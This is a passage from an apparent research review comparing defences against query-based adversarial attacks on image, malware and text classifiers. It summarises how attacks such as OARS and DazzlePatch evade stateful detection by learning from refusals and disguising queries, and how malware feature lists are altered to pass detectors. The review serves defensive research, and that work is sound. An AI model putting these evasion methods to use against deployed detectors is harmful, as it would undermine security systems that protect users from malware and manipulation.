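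The perturbation budget ε applies only to the attack's final picture, so the attacker may send anything before it. If every query did stay within ε of the original picture, any two would differ by at most 2ε at each pixel. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced one of the best-known stateful defences, treats such similarity as unavoidable because the attack must end at a picture very close to the original, but this doesn't restrict the earlier queries.

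In the two-feature example, the attacker's first three queries were only 0.1 to 0.14 apart. If the service refuses any query within 0.3 of an earlier one, the attacker gets an answer for the original input but not for the two small test steps. But an attacker who raises each feature by 0.5 instead gets margins of 2.2 and 0.7, which reveal the same two signs. The final query is also at least 0.5 from every earlier one, so the service never refuses. To catch this attacker, the owner would need a threshold above 0.5, which would also block honest users whose inputs are that close together. On a real network, such long steps would reveal the signs less reliably.

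### Paying in accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first defence of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They trained an encoder, a network that turns each picture into 256 numbers that change little when the picture is rotated, shifted or brightened. The service measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar queries from the same account, and bans the account if the average falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training pictures sent in random order.

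The attackers saw only labels and had to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label at an ε of 0.05. Existing attacks still succeeded on every picture, but only if the attacker opened a new account after each ban. NES needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 bans on average. Boundary Attack, which walks along the decision boundary in small random steps, needed 14,720 queries and 288 bans. Both attacks triggered about one ban per 51 queries, which is about the fastest possible when the defence's test needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The number of accounts therefore depended mainly on how many queries the attack took.

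Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack called query blinding. The attacker alters each query in a way meant to make the encoder's output look like that of a new picture while keeping the classifier's output similar. The attacker knew how the defence worked and had training data, but didn't have the encoder. The best version, which used a network trained to make these alterations, succeeded on 76% of pictures with an average of 97 bans. The same attack would have triggered only 12 bans if the service had compared raw pixels instead of the encoder's output, so most of the bans depended on the encoder.

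An attacker could also avoid bans by pausing until the service deletes its record of the earlier queries. If the service stores queries for 100 hours and the attacker has 97 detections to avoid, this would take more than a year. If the service instead stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could displace the earlier ones by sending unrelated pictures. Each adversarial example would then cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defence.

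Attacks soon needed fewer accounts because they became faster. When Feng and colleagues ran newer attacks against the same defence, HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts on average, SurFree three and Square Attack two, with success rates of 98% to 100%. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches random directions for the nearest boundary. None of these attacks disguised its queries. HopSkipJump had to produce a chosen wrong label, as did Boundary Attack, which had needed 288 accounts. SurFree and Square Attack had the easier task of producing any wrong label.

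### One memory for all users

Blacklight compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by using extra accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into overlapping windows, computes a hash (a short code) for each window and keeps 50 of the hashes. If enough of them match those of an earlier query, the service refuses to answer. The Blacklight paper proposes deleting the stored hashes once a day, and estimates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years. PIHA, a similar defence, blurs the picture and makes its fingerprint from local colour patterns.

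Feng and colleagues found a much quicker way past both defences. From each refusal, the attacker learns that a query was too close to an earlier one. In their strategy, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), the attacker uses refusals to work out how far apart queries have to be, then keeps them just far enough apart. The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier and doesn't need to know which defence is in place, if any. Knowing the general idea of the defence is enough, as with direction-switching against AAA.

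They adapted six attacks in this way and tested them against four defences, one of them for malware. The table gives success rates on 100 ImageNet images, with a limit of 100,000 queries and an ε of 0.05 (or a comparable ℓ2 limit). NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label.

| Attack | Blacklight, standard | Blacklight, adapted | Queries per success, adapted | PIHA, standard | PIHA, adapted |
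|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 | 14% | 92% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 84% | 173 | 28% | 87% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 27,620 | 0% | 91% |
| QEBA | 0% | 50% | 37,924 | 0% | 96% |
| SurFree | 0% | 93% | 1,006 | 0% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 38% | 4,262 | 0% | 46% |

The 0% success rates overstate the defences' strength, because the standard attacker stopped at the first refusal. When SurFree tried a different query after each refusal, without learning the right spacing between queries, its success rate rose to 71% against Blacklight and 100% against PIHA. Retrying helped much less for attacks that estimate gradients, which rely on many closely spaced queries. HopSkipJump and QEBA stayed at 0% against both defences until they learned the right spacing.

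Query blinding, the earlier adaptive attack, mostly failed here. Its random rotations, shifts and zooms disrupted the attacker's search as well as the fingerprint. Only Square Attack did fairly well with it, with a 25% success rate against Blacklight, and its successful attacks took just two queries on average.

The defences made attacks only slightly more expensive. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended network and 1,540 against Blacklight, a difference of less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18. Even when Blacklight and PIHA were used together, the adapted Square Attack still succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

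OARS depends on recognising a refusal. A service could return a random label instead of refusing, but Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker could detect this from the pattern of answers. Random labels would also give honest users wrong answers after a false alarm.

### Catching more attacks means refusing more users

A defender can respond to attackers who space out their queries by setting a stricter threshold. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that it would also flag pictures that were less alike. The share of ordinary pictures flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. For a service with a million honest queries a day, that means 9,000 refusals instead of 2,000. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attackers learned how different their queries now had to be.

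Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) study this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Suppose the attacker adds random noise $\delta$ to a picture, with standard deviation $\beta$ for each value. Let $M$ be the average distance between two ordinary pictures, and let $K_U$ and $K_L$ be the most and the least by which the fingerprint can stretch a distance. If the false-alarm rate is $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$, their theorem limits the detection rate to

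$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le \Pr\left[\, \|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}}} \,\right].$$

The limit falls as the attacker uses more noise and rises as the owner accepts more false alarms, but it gives little information about the size of the effect. Going from 0.1% to 1% false alarms increases the distance on the right by only about 1%. Ordinary pictures are also usually much further apart than attack queries, and when they are, the theorem allows a detection rate close to 100%.

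The experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. They measured false alarms for Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures, and detection on noisy copies of 100. More widely spaced queries were harder to detect at any given false-alarm rate, and on ImageNet both defences performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01. But gradients estimated from widely spaced queries were less useful for fooling the classifier. The OARS results suggest that attackers can usually succeed despite this.

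### Judging the whole sequence

Two later defences examine how queries relate to one another rather than checking whether any two are too close. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced one of them in *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA). The service links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two have almost nothing in common. An attack's queries therefore form one large connected group, even if every pair stays below Blacklight's threshold. The service then adds up the similarities within each group, so a hundred links with a similarity of 0.3 total 30, while the single link between two nearly identical holiday photographs totals less than 1. Groups with unusually high totals go to a small neural network trained to recognise attacks by the shape of the group.

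With OARS, the six attacks succeeded against QPA on an average of 4.08% of pictures across four datasets, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. None succeeded against QPA on ImageNet. The highest success rate against QPA was 20%, for Square Attack on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues explain that some attacks on CIFAR-10 finish within ten queries, while QPA needs about 20 on average to detect an attack.

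The comparison isn't entirely fair. Li and colleagues probably took their OARS success rates for Blacklight and PIHA from Feng and colleagues, since the figures are identical on all three datasets that both papers use. Feng and colleagues ran Square Attack under an ℓ∞ limit, but Li and colleagues list it with an ℓ2 limit, and that difference turned out to matter a great deal. OARS was also designed for defences that compare single queries, and nobody had yet adapted an attack to QPA.

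Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) take a different approach in *Mind the Gap*. Their defence, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), looks at the change from each query to the next and measures the angle between successive changes. Suppose an attacker tests three random directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ from the same point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions of equal length are almost exactly perpendicular, so

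$$\cos\angle(u_2 - u_1,\; u_3 - u_2) \approx \frac{-\|u\|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\|u\| \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\|u\|} = -\frac{1}{2} .$$

HopSkipJump produces many values near −0.5, and many at 1 and −1, as expected from a binary search along a straight line. Ordinary pictures give widely scattered values. GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 values and feeds it to a small network trained to recognise six attacks. Spacing the queries further apart doesn't change the angles, which explains why OARS fails. In tests by Park and colleagues, the OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time.

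An attacker who knows how GWAD works can mix unrelated pictures in with the attack. In tests, GWAD still detected every attack with up to 1.5 unrelated pictures per attack query. Detection fell to about 80% with two and to practically zero with ten. Adding a filter that discards queries unlike any of the last 100 or so brought detection back above 99%.

On a busy service, other customers' queries would have the same effect as the attacker's unrelated pictures. With a shared history, the filter might not help if thousands of other queries arrive between one attack query and the next. The owner could keep a separate history for each account, but then the attacker could split the attack queries between accounts, which is the weakness Blacklight's shared memory was meant to remove.

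Both defences also aimed to reduce false alarms, which depend heavily on what honest users send. An honest user might send consecutive video frames, which are as similar to one another as many attack queries are. The last row of the table comes from Li and colleagues, and the other rows come from Park and colleagues.

| Honest queries | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures in random order | 0.16% | 0.14% | – | 0.03% |
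| Street scenes filmed from a car | 2.17% | 1.43% | – | 0.00% |
| Infrared pictures from the air | 16.92% | – | – | 1.29% |
| Heads in consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | – | 17.99% |
| Video frames of faces | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% | – |

A company that classifies holiday photographs could accept any of these defences, but one that classifies video would have to rule out Blacklight, PIHA and perhaps GWAD.

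### The newer defences under attack

In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested QPA, GWAD and a third defence in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The third defence, from *AdvQDet* (2024), fingerprints pictures with a version of CLIP, a large image network, fine-tuned to give a picture and its adversarially altered copies similar fingerprints. It usually detects an attack within three queries, then returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier picture, so the attacker learns nothing new. Each defence's designers had reported almost complete protection against OARS.

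GWAD failed against the unadapted Square Attack. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the attacker could see the classifier's scores and take up to 8,000 steps. At an ε of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of the pictures, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries. Most of the changes to the pictures exceeded the ℓ2 limit that Park and colleagues had used. But at an ε of 0.01, 63.7% of the pictures had an adversarial example that also met that limit.

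Park and colleagues tested Square Attack only in its OARS version, which changes several squares at once. Ali and colleagues found that GWAD detects attacks that change several squares better than attacks that change one, so adapting Square Attack to older defences had made it easier for GWAD to detect. Square Attack was also not among the six attacks GWAD's network was trained to recognise, but GWAD detected two other attacks outside that set, QEBA and SurFree, every time.

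Square Attack's success against QPA depended on the norm. It succeeded on 1% of ImageNet images under an ℓ2 limit and on 32.5% under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Changing many squares at once, instead of one, raised the ℓ∞ rate to 59.5%. QPA flagged 98% of the queries in the one-square version, so that version must have succeeded with very few unflagged queries.

AdvQDet resisted attack better. The standard Square Attack succeeded on only 4.5% of pictures, all on the first query, when AdvQDet had no earlier queries to compare. Ali and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack called DazzlePatch. Only the final picture has to resemble the original, so DazzlePatch hides the part under attack inside a series of unrelated pictures, which gives each query a different fingerprint. At the end, the attacker restores the rest of the original and hopes that the classifier still gets it wrong.

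They also let the attacker restart with new random choices after the service emptied its memory, and counted the attack on a picture as successful if any run worked. The table shows results on 200 ImageNet pictures. The last two columns are for DazzlePatch, first against AdvQDet alone and then against AdvQDet combined with random cropping and resizing of each query.

| Restarts | Largest ε | Square Attack, many squares | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with cropping |
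|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 21 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The attacker's success rate rises to 75.5% partly because the attacker keeps trying and partly because the perturbation budget is larger, and the table's last rows don't show how much each contributes. At the ε of 0.05 used in AdvQDet's original tests, the success rate never exceeded 39%. AdvQDet is therefore the strongest of the three defences, and the only one that stopped an attack designed for it on most pictures at the original budget.

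Random cropping helps because it cuts away part of the unrelated border that hides the attack. Ali and colleagues report that it reduces the success rate by up to 26.5%, meaning percentage points (from 75.5% to 49.0%). Cropping helped proportionally more at the smaller budget, where it nearly halved the success rate. With cropping, the single-run rate rose from 11% to 17% when the attacker had 5,000 queries instead of 700 and averaged over more of them.

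AdvQDet's weakness is false alarms. When Ali and colleagues sent it German traffic signs, it flagged 91% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 at one threshold and 32% at a stricter one. Signs for different speed limits look much alike, and AdvQDet gives a flagged picture the stored answer for the earlier picture it resembles. A driver's camera could therefore receive the wrong speed limit even without an attacker.

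### What a flagged query costs

Studies of undefended classifiers count every query equally. With a stateful defence, a flagged query can be far worse for the attacker than an unflagged one, depending on how the service responds. In tests by Chen and colleagues, disguising Boundary Attack's queries more than doubled the number it needed, from 14,700 to 34,200, but reduced bans from 288 to 240. The disguised attack is worse if the attacker pays per query and better if the attacker has to open a new account after each ban, although it also succeeded less often.

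Blacklight and QPA assume that accounts cost nothing, so they refuse queries instead of banning accounts. An attacker can therefore continue after any number of refusals. In DazzlePatch's first run against AdvQDet, AdvQDet flagged 41% of its queries, or roughly 280 of the 700 allowed per picture. If a service had closed an account after each flagged query, the attacker would have needed hundreds of accounts for each picture. QPA flagged only 2.6% of DazzlePatch's queries, or about 18. Banning accounts would therefore add much more to AdvQDet's protection than to QPA's, but honest users would lose their accounts to false alarms.

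Rate limits barely matter in these tests. Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so even 100,000 queries would have taken less than an hour. The time between memory resets matters more. Li and colleagues empty QPA's memory every 24 hours and estimate that an attacker who stopped at each detection until the next reset would need 333 days. An average attack takes 6,721 queries, and QPA detects it after about 20. The time varies widely between attacks. SurFree takes only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA needs 45 to detect it, so the same calculation gives about four days.

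Few of these studies compare defences at equal false-alarm rates. Feng and colleagues held Blacklight's rate at 0.2% when they changed its fingerprint settings, but used each defence's default threshold when they compared it with PIHA. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, QPA flagged a larger share of legitimate queries than Blacklight did in four of six cases. Hooda and colleagues compared Blacklight and PIHA across the whole range of thresholds and found that PIHA detected more noisy queries on ImageNet at the same false-alarm rate. Yet at the default thresholds, five of the six OARS attacks succeeded more often against PIHA. The default settings may account for the difference, or how well a defence detects single noisy queries may not predict how well it stops an attack that learns from refusals.

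No stateful defence can detect an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate and submits it once. Chen and colleagues recommend combining their defence with training on adversarial examples made for several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. They also tested an attacker who trained a small surrogate for each picture from widely spaced queries. This attacker succeeded on only 14% of pictures, with 82 bans on average, but started with no surrogate and no training data. Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested stateful defences against transfer attacks.

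## Does the answer differ for malware detectors and other data?

Nearly all of the experiments so far attacked image classifiers. Researchers have tested malware detectors less often, but two studies from 2023 tested defended detectors against an attacker who can query them and knows part of the system. Most of the defences did little to stop this attacker. One stateful defence, MalProtect, limited the attacker's success rate to about 20%, but the attacker didn't know it was there.

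### How malware differs from pictures

A malware detector labels programs as malicious or benign. Many detectors represent a program as a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has a certain feature, such as a permission it requests or a network address it contacts. An attacker can change a pixel by as little as 1/255 but can only add or remove a whole feature. The altered program must also still work. Attackers can usually add features without affecting what a program does, but removing them is harder and often impossible.

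These rules take the place of ε, which has no natural equivalent here. An image attacker must make small changes so that a cat still looks like a cat, but a program can have 500 extra features and be just as malicious. Suppose a linear detector classifies a program as malware by a margin of 1.2, and the attacker can add any of 40 harmless features, each of which lowers the margin by 0.05. With a limit of 20 additions, the margin falls only to 0.2 and the attack fails. Without a limit, 25 additions are enough. The share of malicious programs that have an adversarial example may therefore be close to 100%, unless the detector ignores features that anybody can add.

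Ordinary image attacks fail under these rules. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) tried HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack and ZOO on an adversarially trained malware detector, rounding the results to ones and zeros and reversing any change that might break the program. None of the three attacks got any programs past the detector, while a simple attack designed for malware succeeded on more than 80%. Testing with only the image attacks would have made the detector look secure.

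### What the attacker knows

The same two researchers wrote both of the 2023 studies and used similar attackers. The gray-box attacker has the detector's training data, and so knows how often each feature occurs in benign programs. It sees only labels, and doesn't know the detector's parameters or which defence is in place. The attack prioritises features that are common in benign programs and checks the label after each change, whereas a black-box attacker adds features in random order. In the linear example, the feature frequencies are a rough guide to the signs of the weights, which an image attacker has to discover through queries.

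Both studies report the evasion rate, the share of malicious programs that the attacker gets labelled as benign, on about 230 programs per dataset. The attacks altered lists of the programs' features, not the programs themselves. In earlier work that followed similar rules, more than 60% of the altered programs ran as expected, so some of the successful attacks below might not produce working malware.

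### Defences that keep changing

A moving-target defence holds several models and changes which one answers, so that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. Rashid and Such (2023) tested four of these in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. DeepMTD and Morphence replace their models from time to time, while MTDeep and StratDef are meant to pick a model for each query. For comparison, they also tested an adversarially trained network, a majority vote and a "veto" vote, which labels a program as malware if any of its models does. The averages in the table cover all seven defences.

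| Attack and target | DREBIN (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-box, undefended network | 98.6% | 99.5% | – |
| Gray-box, average over the defences | 84.6% | 91.0% | 79.6% |
| Black-box, average over the defences | 72.0% | 69.0% | 90.3% |

On average, the defences lowered the gray-box attack's success rate by 14 percentage points on DREBIN and 8.5 on SLEIPNIR. The drop was probably smaller when the attacker had plenty of queries, because the averages include tests with low query limits. Against some of the defences, the success rate was as high as 99% on DREBIN and 94% on SLEIPNIR.

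Rashid and Such estimate that knowing the feature frequencies raised the evasion rate by about 20%. Their averages support this only for SLEIPNIR, where the rate rose by 22 points. It rose by about 13 points on DREBIN, and on AndroZoo the gray-box attacker did almost 11 points worse. The AndroZoo result may be due to the low query limits, if the black-box average excludes them. Knowing the frequencies more clearly reduced the number of queries, and the average fell by 44% on SLEIPNIR.

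The moving-target defences did badly mainly because they rarely switched models. MTDeep's optimiser settled on a single model, which then answered every query. DeepMTD replaces its models only when the system is idle. Morphence gives consistent answers until it has received a set number of queries. Rashid and Such estimated that number at about 1,000 by sending the same program repeatedly and noting when the label changed. On DREBIN, fewer than 80 queries defeated most of the defences, so an attacker could finish long before Morphence replaced any models.

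StratDef did change its answers, so on SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo, a program that had evaded it once evaded it again only about half the time. The evasion rate counts such a program as a full success. This is reasonable if the attacker needs to get through only once, but it overstates the danger if the detector scans the same program repeatedly.

The attacker in this study didn't adapt to the defences. An attacker who knew about them could have run the same attack, so these evasion rates are a minimum for a better-informed attacker with the same data and queries. A failed unadapted attack, such as the one against MalProtect, is much harder to interpret.

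### MalProtect and earlier stateful defences

MalProtect compares each query with the last 10,000 from all users. It also measures how many features the queried program has, how many it shares with earlier queries, and how badly an autoencoder trained on ordinary programs reconstructs it. A small model combines these scores to detect whether an attack is under way. If so, the service answers "malware". The attacker therefore doesn't get the open refusals that the OARS strategy uses against image defences to learn how far apart to space queries.

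Rashid and Such compared MalProtect with three earlier approaches. The simplest, which they call L0, flags any two queries that differ in fewer than ten features. PRADA, designed to detect people copying a model, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution. SD adapts Chen, Carlini and Wagner's defence, which bans accounts, to lists of features. Rashid and Such added each of these to six detectors that already had another defence. The table gives the gray-box attacker's average evasion rate across the six.

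| Stateful defence added | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| L0 | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62.0% |
| SD | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect | 13% | 5% | 6% |

The first row gives the highest average at any query limit, while the rows for the three earlier defences seem to average over all the limits, so these defences may have helped less than they appear to in the table. PRADA had a low rate on SLEIPNIR (19.3%), but it also flagged many benign programs. MalProtect's false-alarm rate stayed close to that of the detector alone. The highest evasion rate against MalProtect on any detector was about 20%, and it typically detected the attack within two to six queries.

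The comparison probably favours MalProtect because of how the attack worked. In the moving-target study, the gray-box attacker added one feature at a time. L0 would have flagged that attack at the second query, because the two programs would differ by only one feature. In the MalProtect study, the attacker added a batch of random size with each query. Large batches keep queries far enough apart to get past L0, but they produce programs with a suspicious number of features, which MalProtect measures directly. The same thing happened with images when GWAD was tested against a version of Square Attack adapted to older defences.

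#### Was the attack adapted to MalProtect?

The 20% result is for a gray-box attacker that didn't know MalProtect existed. An attack designed for MalProtect could do better, as direction-switching did against AAA.

Rashid and Such ran a separate adaptive attack in which the attacker had complete knowledge of MalProtect. The attacker limited the size of each batch and removed some features between queries to make the programs look more normal and less alike. The evasion rate hardly rose, and it sometimes fell as the attacker removed more features, probably because some of those features had helped disguise the program. The test covered only the two Android datasets and one detector, the adversarially trained network.

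This attack still chose features largely at random, although the attacker had the autoencoder and the model that combines the scores and could have calculated how each change would affect them. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) calls an attack "oblivious" if it aims only to fool the malware detector. An adaptive attack targets the detector and the added defence together, and its objective penalises any program that the defence would flag. By that standard, the attack on MalProtect was only partly adaptive. The test ruled out two simple changes of tactics, but Tramèr and colleagues found that designers' own adaptive tests are often too weak.

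MalProtect's limited memory is another possible weakness. Rashid and Such note that an attacker could wait for earlier queries to drop out of the history, though they consider this impractical and leave it for future work. A service that receives a million queries a day would replace all 10,000 stored queries in about 14 minutes. The owner could store more, since 50,000 queries take up only about 0.4 MB, but the time per query grows in proportion to the number stored. With 10,000 stored, each query took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the worst case without a faster processor.

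Nobody else seems to have published a test of MalProtect since 2023. Its low evasion rates are good evidence that it works against attackers who don't know about it, but weak evidence that it works against those who do.

### A defence with low rates but no baseline

Some malware detectors use quantities, such as file size or how often each byte value occurs, instead of ones and zeros. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, protect a detector of this type. When the detector is unsure about a program, the defence rounds the program's features more coarsely and also uses a second model, with features the researchers consider harder to manipulate.

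Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% of programs with up to 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJump on 18.7% with up to 3,000. The paper doesn't report how either attack did without the defence, so these low rates are weak evidence that the defence works. Square Attack might have had little success anyway, because it works well on pictures by relying on neighbouring pixels being related, and a list of 2,381 program features has no such structure. It used 2,847 queries on average against this detector, compared with 112 for successful attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. HopSkipJump might also have done poorly without the defence, since it failed completely against the binary detector in the MalProtect study.

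The paper does give both figures for white-box attacks, whose success rates fell from 68–75% without the defence to 31–37% with it. But white-box attacks on undefended image networks succeed almost every time, so rates of around 70% suggest that these attacks were weak or tightly limited. The adaptive attack that Chaudhary and Doppalpudi describe as their strongest succeeded on 31.5% of programs, a lower rate than two of the standard attacks achieved. An attacker who knows the defence can always use a standard attack instead, so the adaptive one was probably badly designed.

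### A "grey-box" test without queries

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated data to pick out rare events, such as those that produce a Higgs boson. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how badly unnoticed flaws in the simulation could mislead a classifier. They therefore replaced the usual ε with a limit on the whole dataset. The attack may alter individual events as long as each feature's distribution and the correlations between features stay almost the same.

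Their "grey-box" attacker knows the network's architecture and training data but not its weights. To simulate this, they trained the same network ten times from different random starting weights, made adversarial events from one network's gradients, and tested them on the others. In the Higgs task, these events changed the label about 70% of the time. That average includes the rate on the network each set of events was made for, where it was 89%, so the rate on the other nine was about 68%.

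Adversarial training lowered the rate to about 20% on average, or 15% when Bechtle and colleagues chose the best of several rounds of training. A second network trained to detect adversarial events lowered it to between 5% and 8%. These reductions are large, but the attacker never queried the defended classifier. The events used to test adversarial training came from undefended networks, much like the vanilla surrogates that did badly against adversarially trained image classifiers. The researchers have good reason to test this way, since a flawed simulation doesn't adjust to a defence, but we can't use their results to predict how a gray-box query attack would do.

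### Text classifiers

To attack a text classifier, an attacker usually first finds out which words matter. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, describe the standard method. The attacker removes or masks part of the text $x$, queries the result $\tilde x$, and measures how far the score of the true class $y$ falls:

$$I_{\tilde x} = f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde x).$$

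The attacker then replaces the most important words with synonyms, using more queries to find which ones work best. The perturbation budget limits how many words can change or how much the meaning can change.

Hoang and colleagues' defence, AdvFooler, adds random noise between the layers of the network, which makes the importance scores unreliable. If the true scores of two words are 0.30 and 0.25, and the noise gives each measurement an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker will rank the words wrongly about 36% of the time. Averaging ten measurements of each word reduces this to about 13%, so the defence has the same potential weakness as the noise defences for images. Hoang and colleagues report that AdvFooler came close to the best existing defences on two datasets, but their attackers are black-box.

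Researchers often test defences for text classifiers against query attacks. For example, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its defence with eleven others under TextFooler, which works in the way just described. But no published study seems to have tested a gray-box query attack on the same text classifier with and without a defence.

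The text attacks called "grey-box" are of other kinds. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, use surrogate models to find the important words and check which substitutions work before trying them on the target. In one test, they tried twelve versions of a short text about bankruptcy on four undefended language models. Eleven versions fooled the first model, four fooled the second, one fooled the third and none fooled the fourth. Chiramal and Soh also describe an earlier "grey-box" attack that needs the target's weights, which most researchers would call white-box.

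Success rates for attacks on text can be overstated, because swapping in a synonym can change the true class. Chiramal and Soh give an example from PWWS, an older attack, that changes "tremendous skill" in a film review to "terrible skill". They count this as a success, but a human reader would probably also find the changed review less favorable.

### Which patterns from images recur?

Feedback from the defended system is as useful to attackers for malware as it is for images. In the moving-target study, black-box attackers who relied on surrogates had average evasion rates of 56% on DREBIN, 12.9% on SLEIPNIR and 50.3% on AndroZoo. Those who queried the target throughout the attack reached 72%, 69% and 90.3%. Even with the training data, the gray-box attacker's surrogates produced no program that got past StratDef on SLEIPNIR, while the gray-box query attack got past nearly all of the defences.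 With images, secret keys likewise stopped examples made on a surrogate but not a query attack.

Adversarial training is the main exception. It greatly reduced Square Attack's success on images, but the adversarially trained malware detector still let through more than 80% of programs in the simple black-box attack. This is probably partly because the detector learned from examples that gradient attacks had made for other models, not from the query attack it later faced. The attacker could also add as many features as needed, so resistance to small changes probably didn't help much.

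More thorough training may do better. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked a detector and retrained it on the results, which raised the average number of queries per successful evasion by up to a hundred times. They note that a single round of adversarial training often fails against attackers who learn from the detector's answers. They tested only three families of malware, and adversarial examples may still exist even if finding them takes more queries. Still, a hundredfold increase would matter a lot when combined with a stateful defence, which gets another chance to detect the attack with every query.

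Malware researchers also test new attacks mainly on ordinary targets. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an attack called MalGuise had the highest success rate of any existing attack of its type, but only against detectors that were trained once and never updated. Nobody had tested it on detectors designed to keep up with changes in malware over time.

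## What experiment would settle the question?

The existing studies are hard to combine because they differ in perturbation budget (ε), query budget, target and attacker. One experiment could remove most of these differences by running the same attackers on the same inputs with and without each defence. The design below is for image classifiers, which most of the evidence covers. A malware version would replace ε with a list of permitted changes.

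### Pictures and classifiers

The experiment could use 5,000 ImageNet pictures and two undefended networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer. Most defences fit around an existing network, so the undefended and defended classifiers can share weights. Adversarial training changes the weights, so an adversarially trained network has to be compared with an undefended network of the same architecture, as in the test by Djilani and colleagues.

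The attackers should attack only pictures that both classifiers label correctly beforehand, so that the two success rates describe the same pictures. Because this rule hides any drop in accuracy that the defence causes, the experimenters should also report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for all 5,000 pictures.

A defence that refuses suspicious inputs can look stronger if it refuses more of them. For such defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting how clean accuracy falls as the refusal threshold gets stricter. The experimenters should also compare stateful defences at the same false-alarm rate, on the same stream of honest queries. That stream should include video frames, which caused many of the false alarms in earlier tests.

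The experiment also needs a control defence that the organisers know how to break. They could make one by planting a weakness in a new defence without telling the attackers. If the attackers can't break the control, their failures against the other defences are little evidence that those defences are robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a similar check for new attacks, using deliberately broken models.

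### Three attackers

Each attacker would run a score-based attack and a label-only attack on both classifiers.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Comparison on the vanilla classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Query access and well-tuned standard attacks | The same attacks |
| Knows the design | Also the defence's code and settings, but not its weights, secret keys or random choices | The best standard attacks |
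| Has a surrogate | Also a similar classifier with the same defence | The best standard attacks, helped by a similar vanilla surrogate |

The attack with a surrogate also needs to be run on the undefended classifier, because surrogates help there too. In a test by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack took an average of 2,317 queries without surrogates and 117 when the attacker first tried examples made on four surrogate models. It succeeded on every picture both times. If the attacker used a surrogate only against the defended classifier, the defence would look weaker than it is.

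Without an attacker who is unaware of the defence, the experiment couldn't measure how much an attacker gains by knowing its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues against testing with an unaware attacker, since surviving one is the bare minimum for a defence. That is a good reason not to treat this attacker's failure as evidence of security.

The same paper sets two conditions for what the owner may keep secret from the second attacker: the owner must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. A key that shuffles pixels meets the first condition, although replacing it means retraining the classifier. A JPEG quality setting fails the second, as Sitawarin and colleagues showed.

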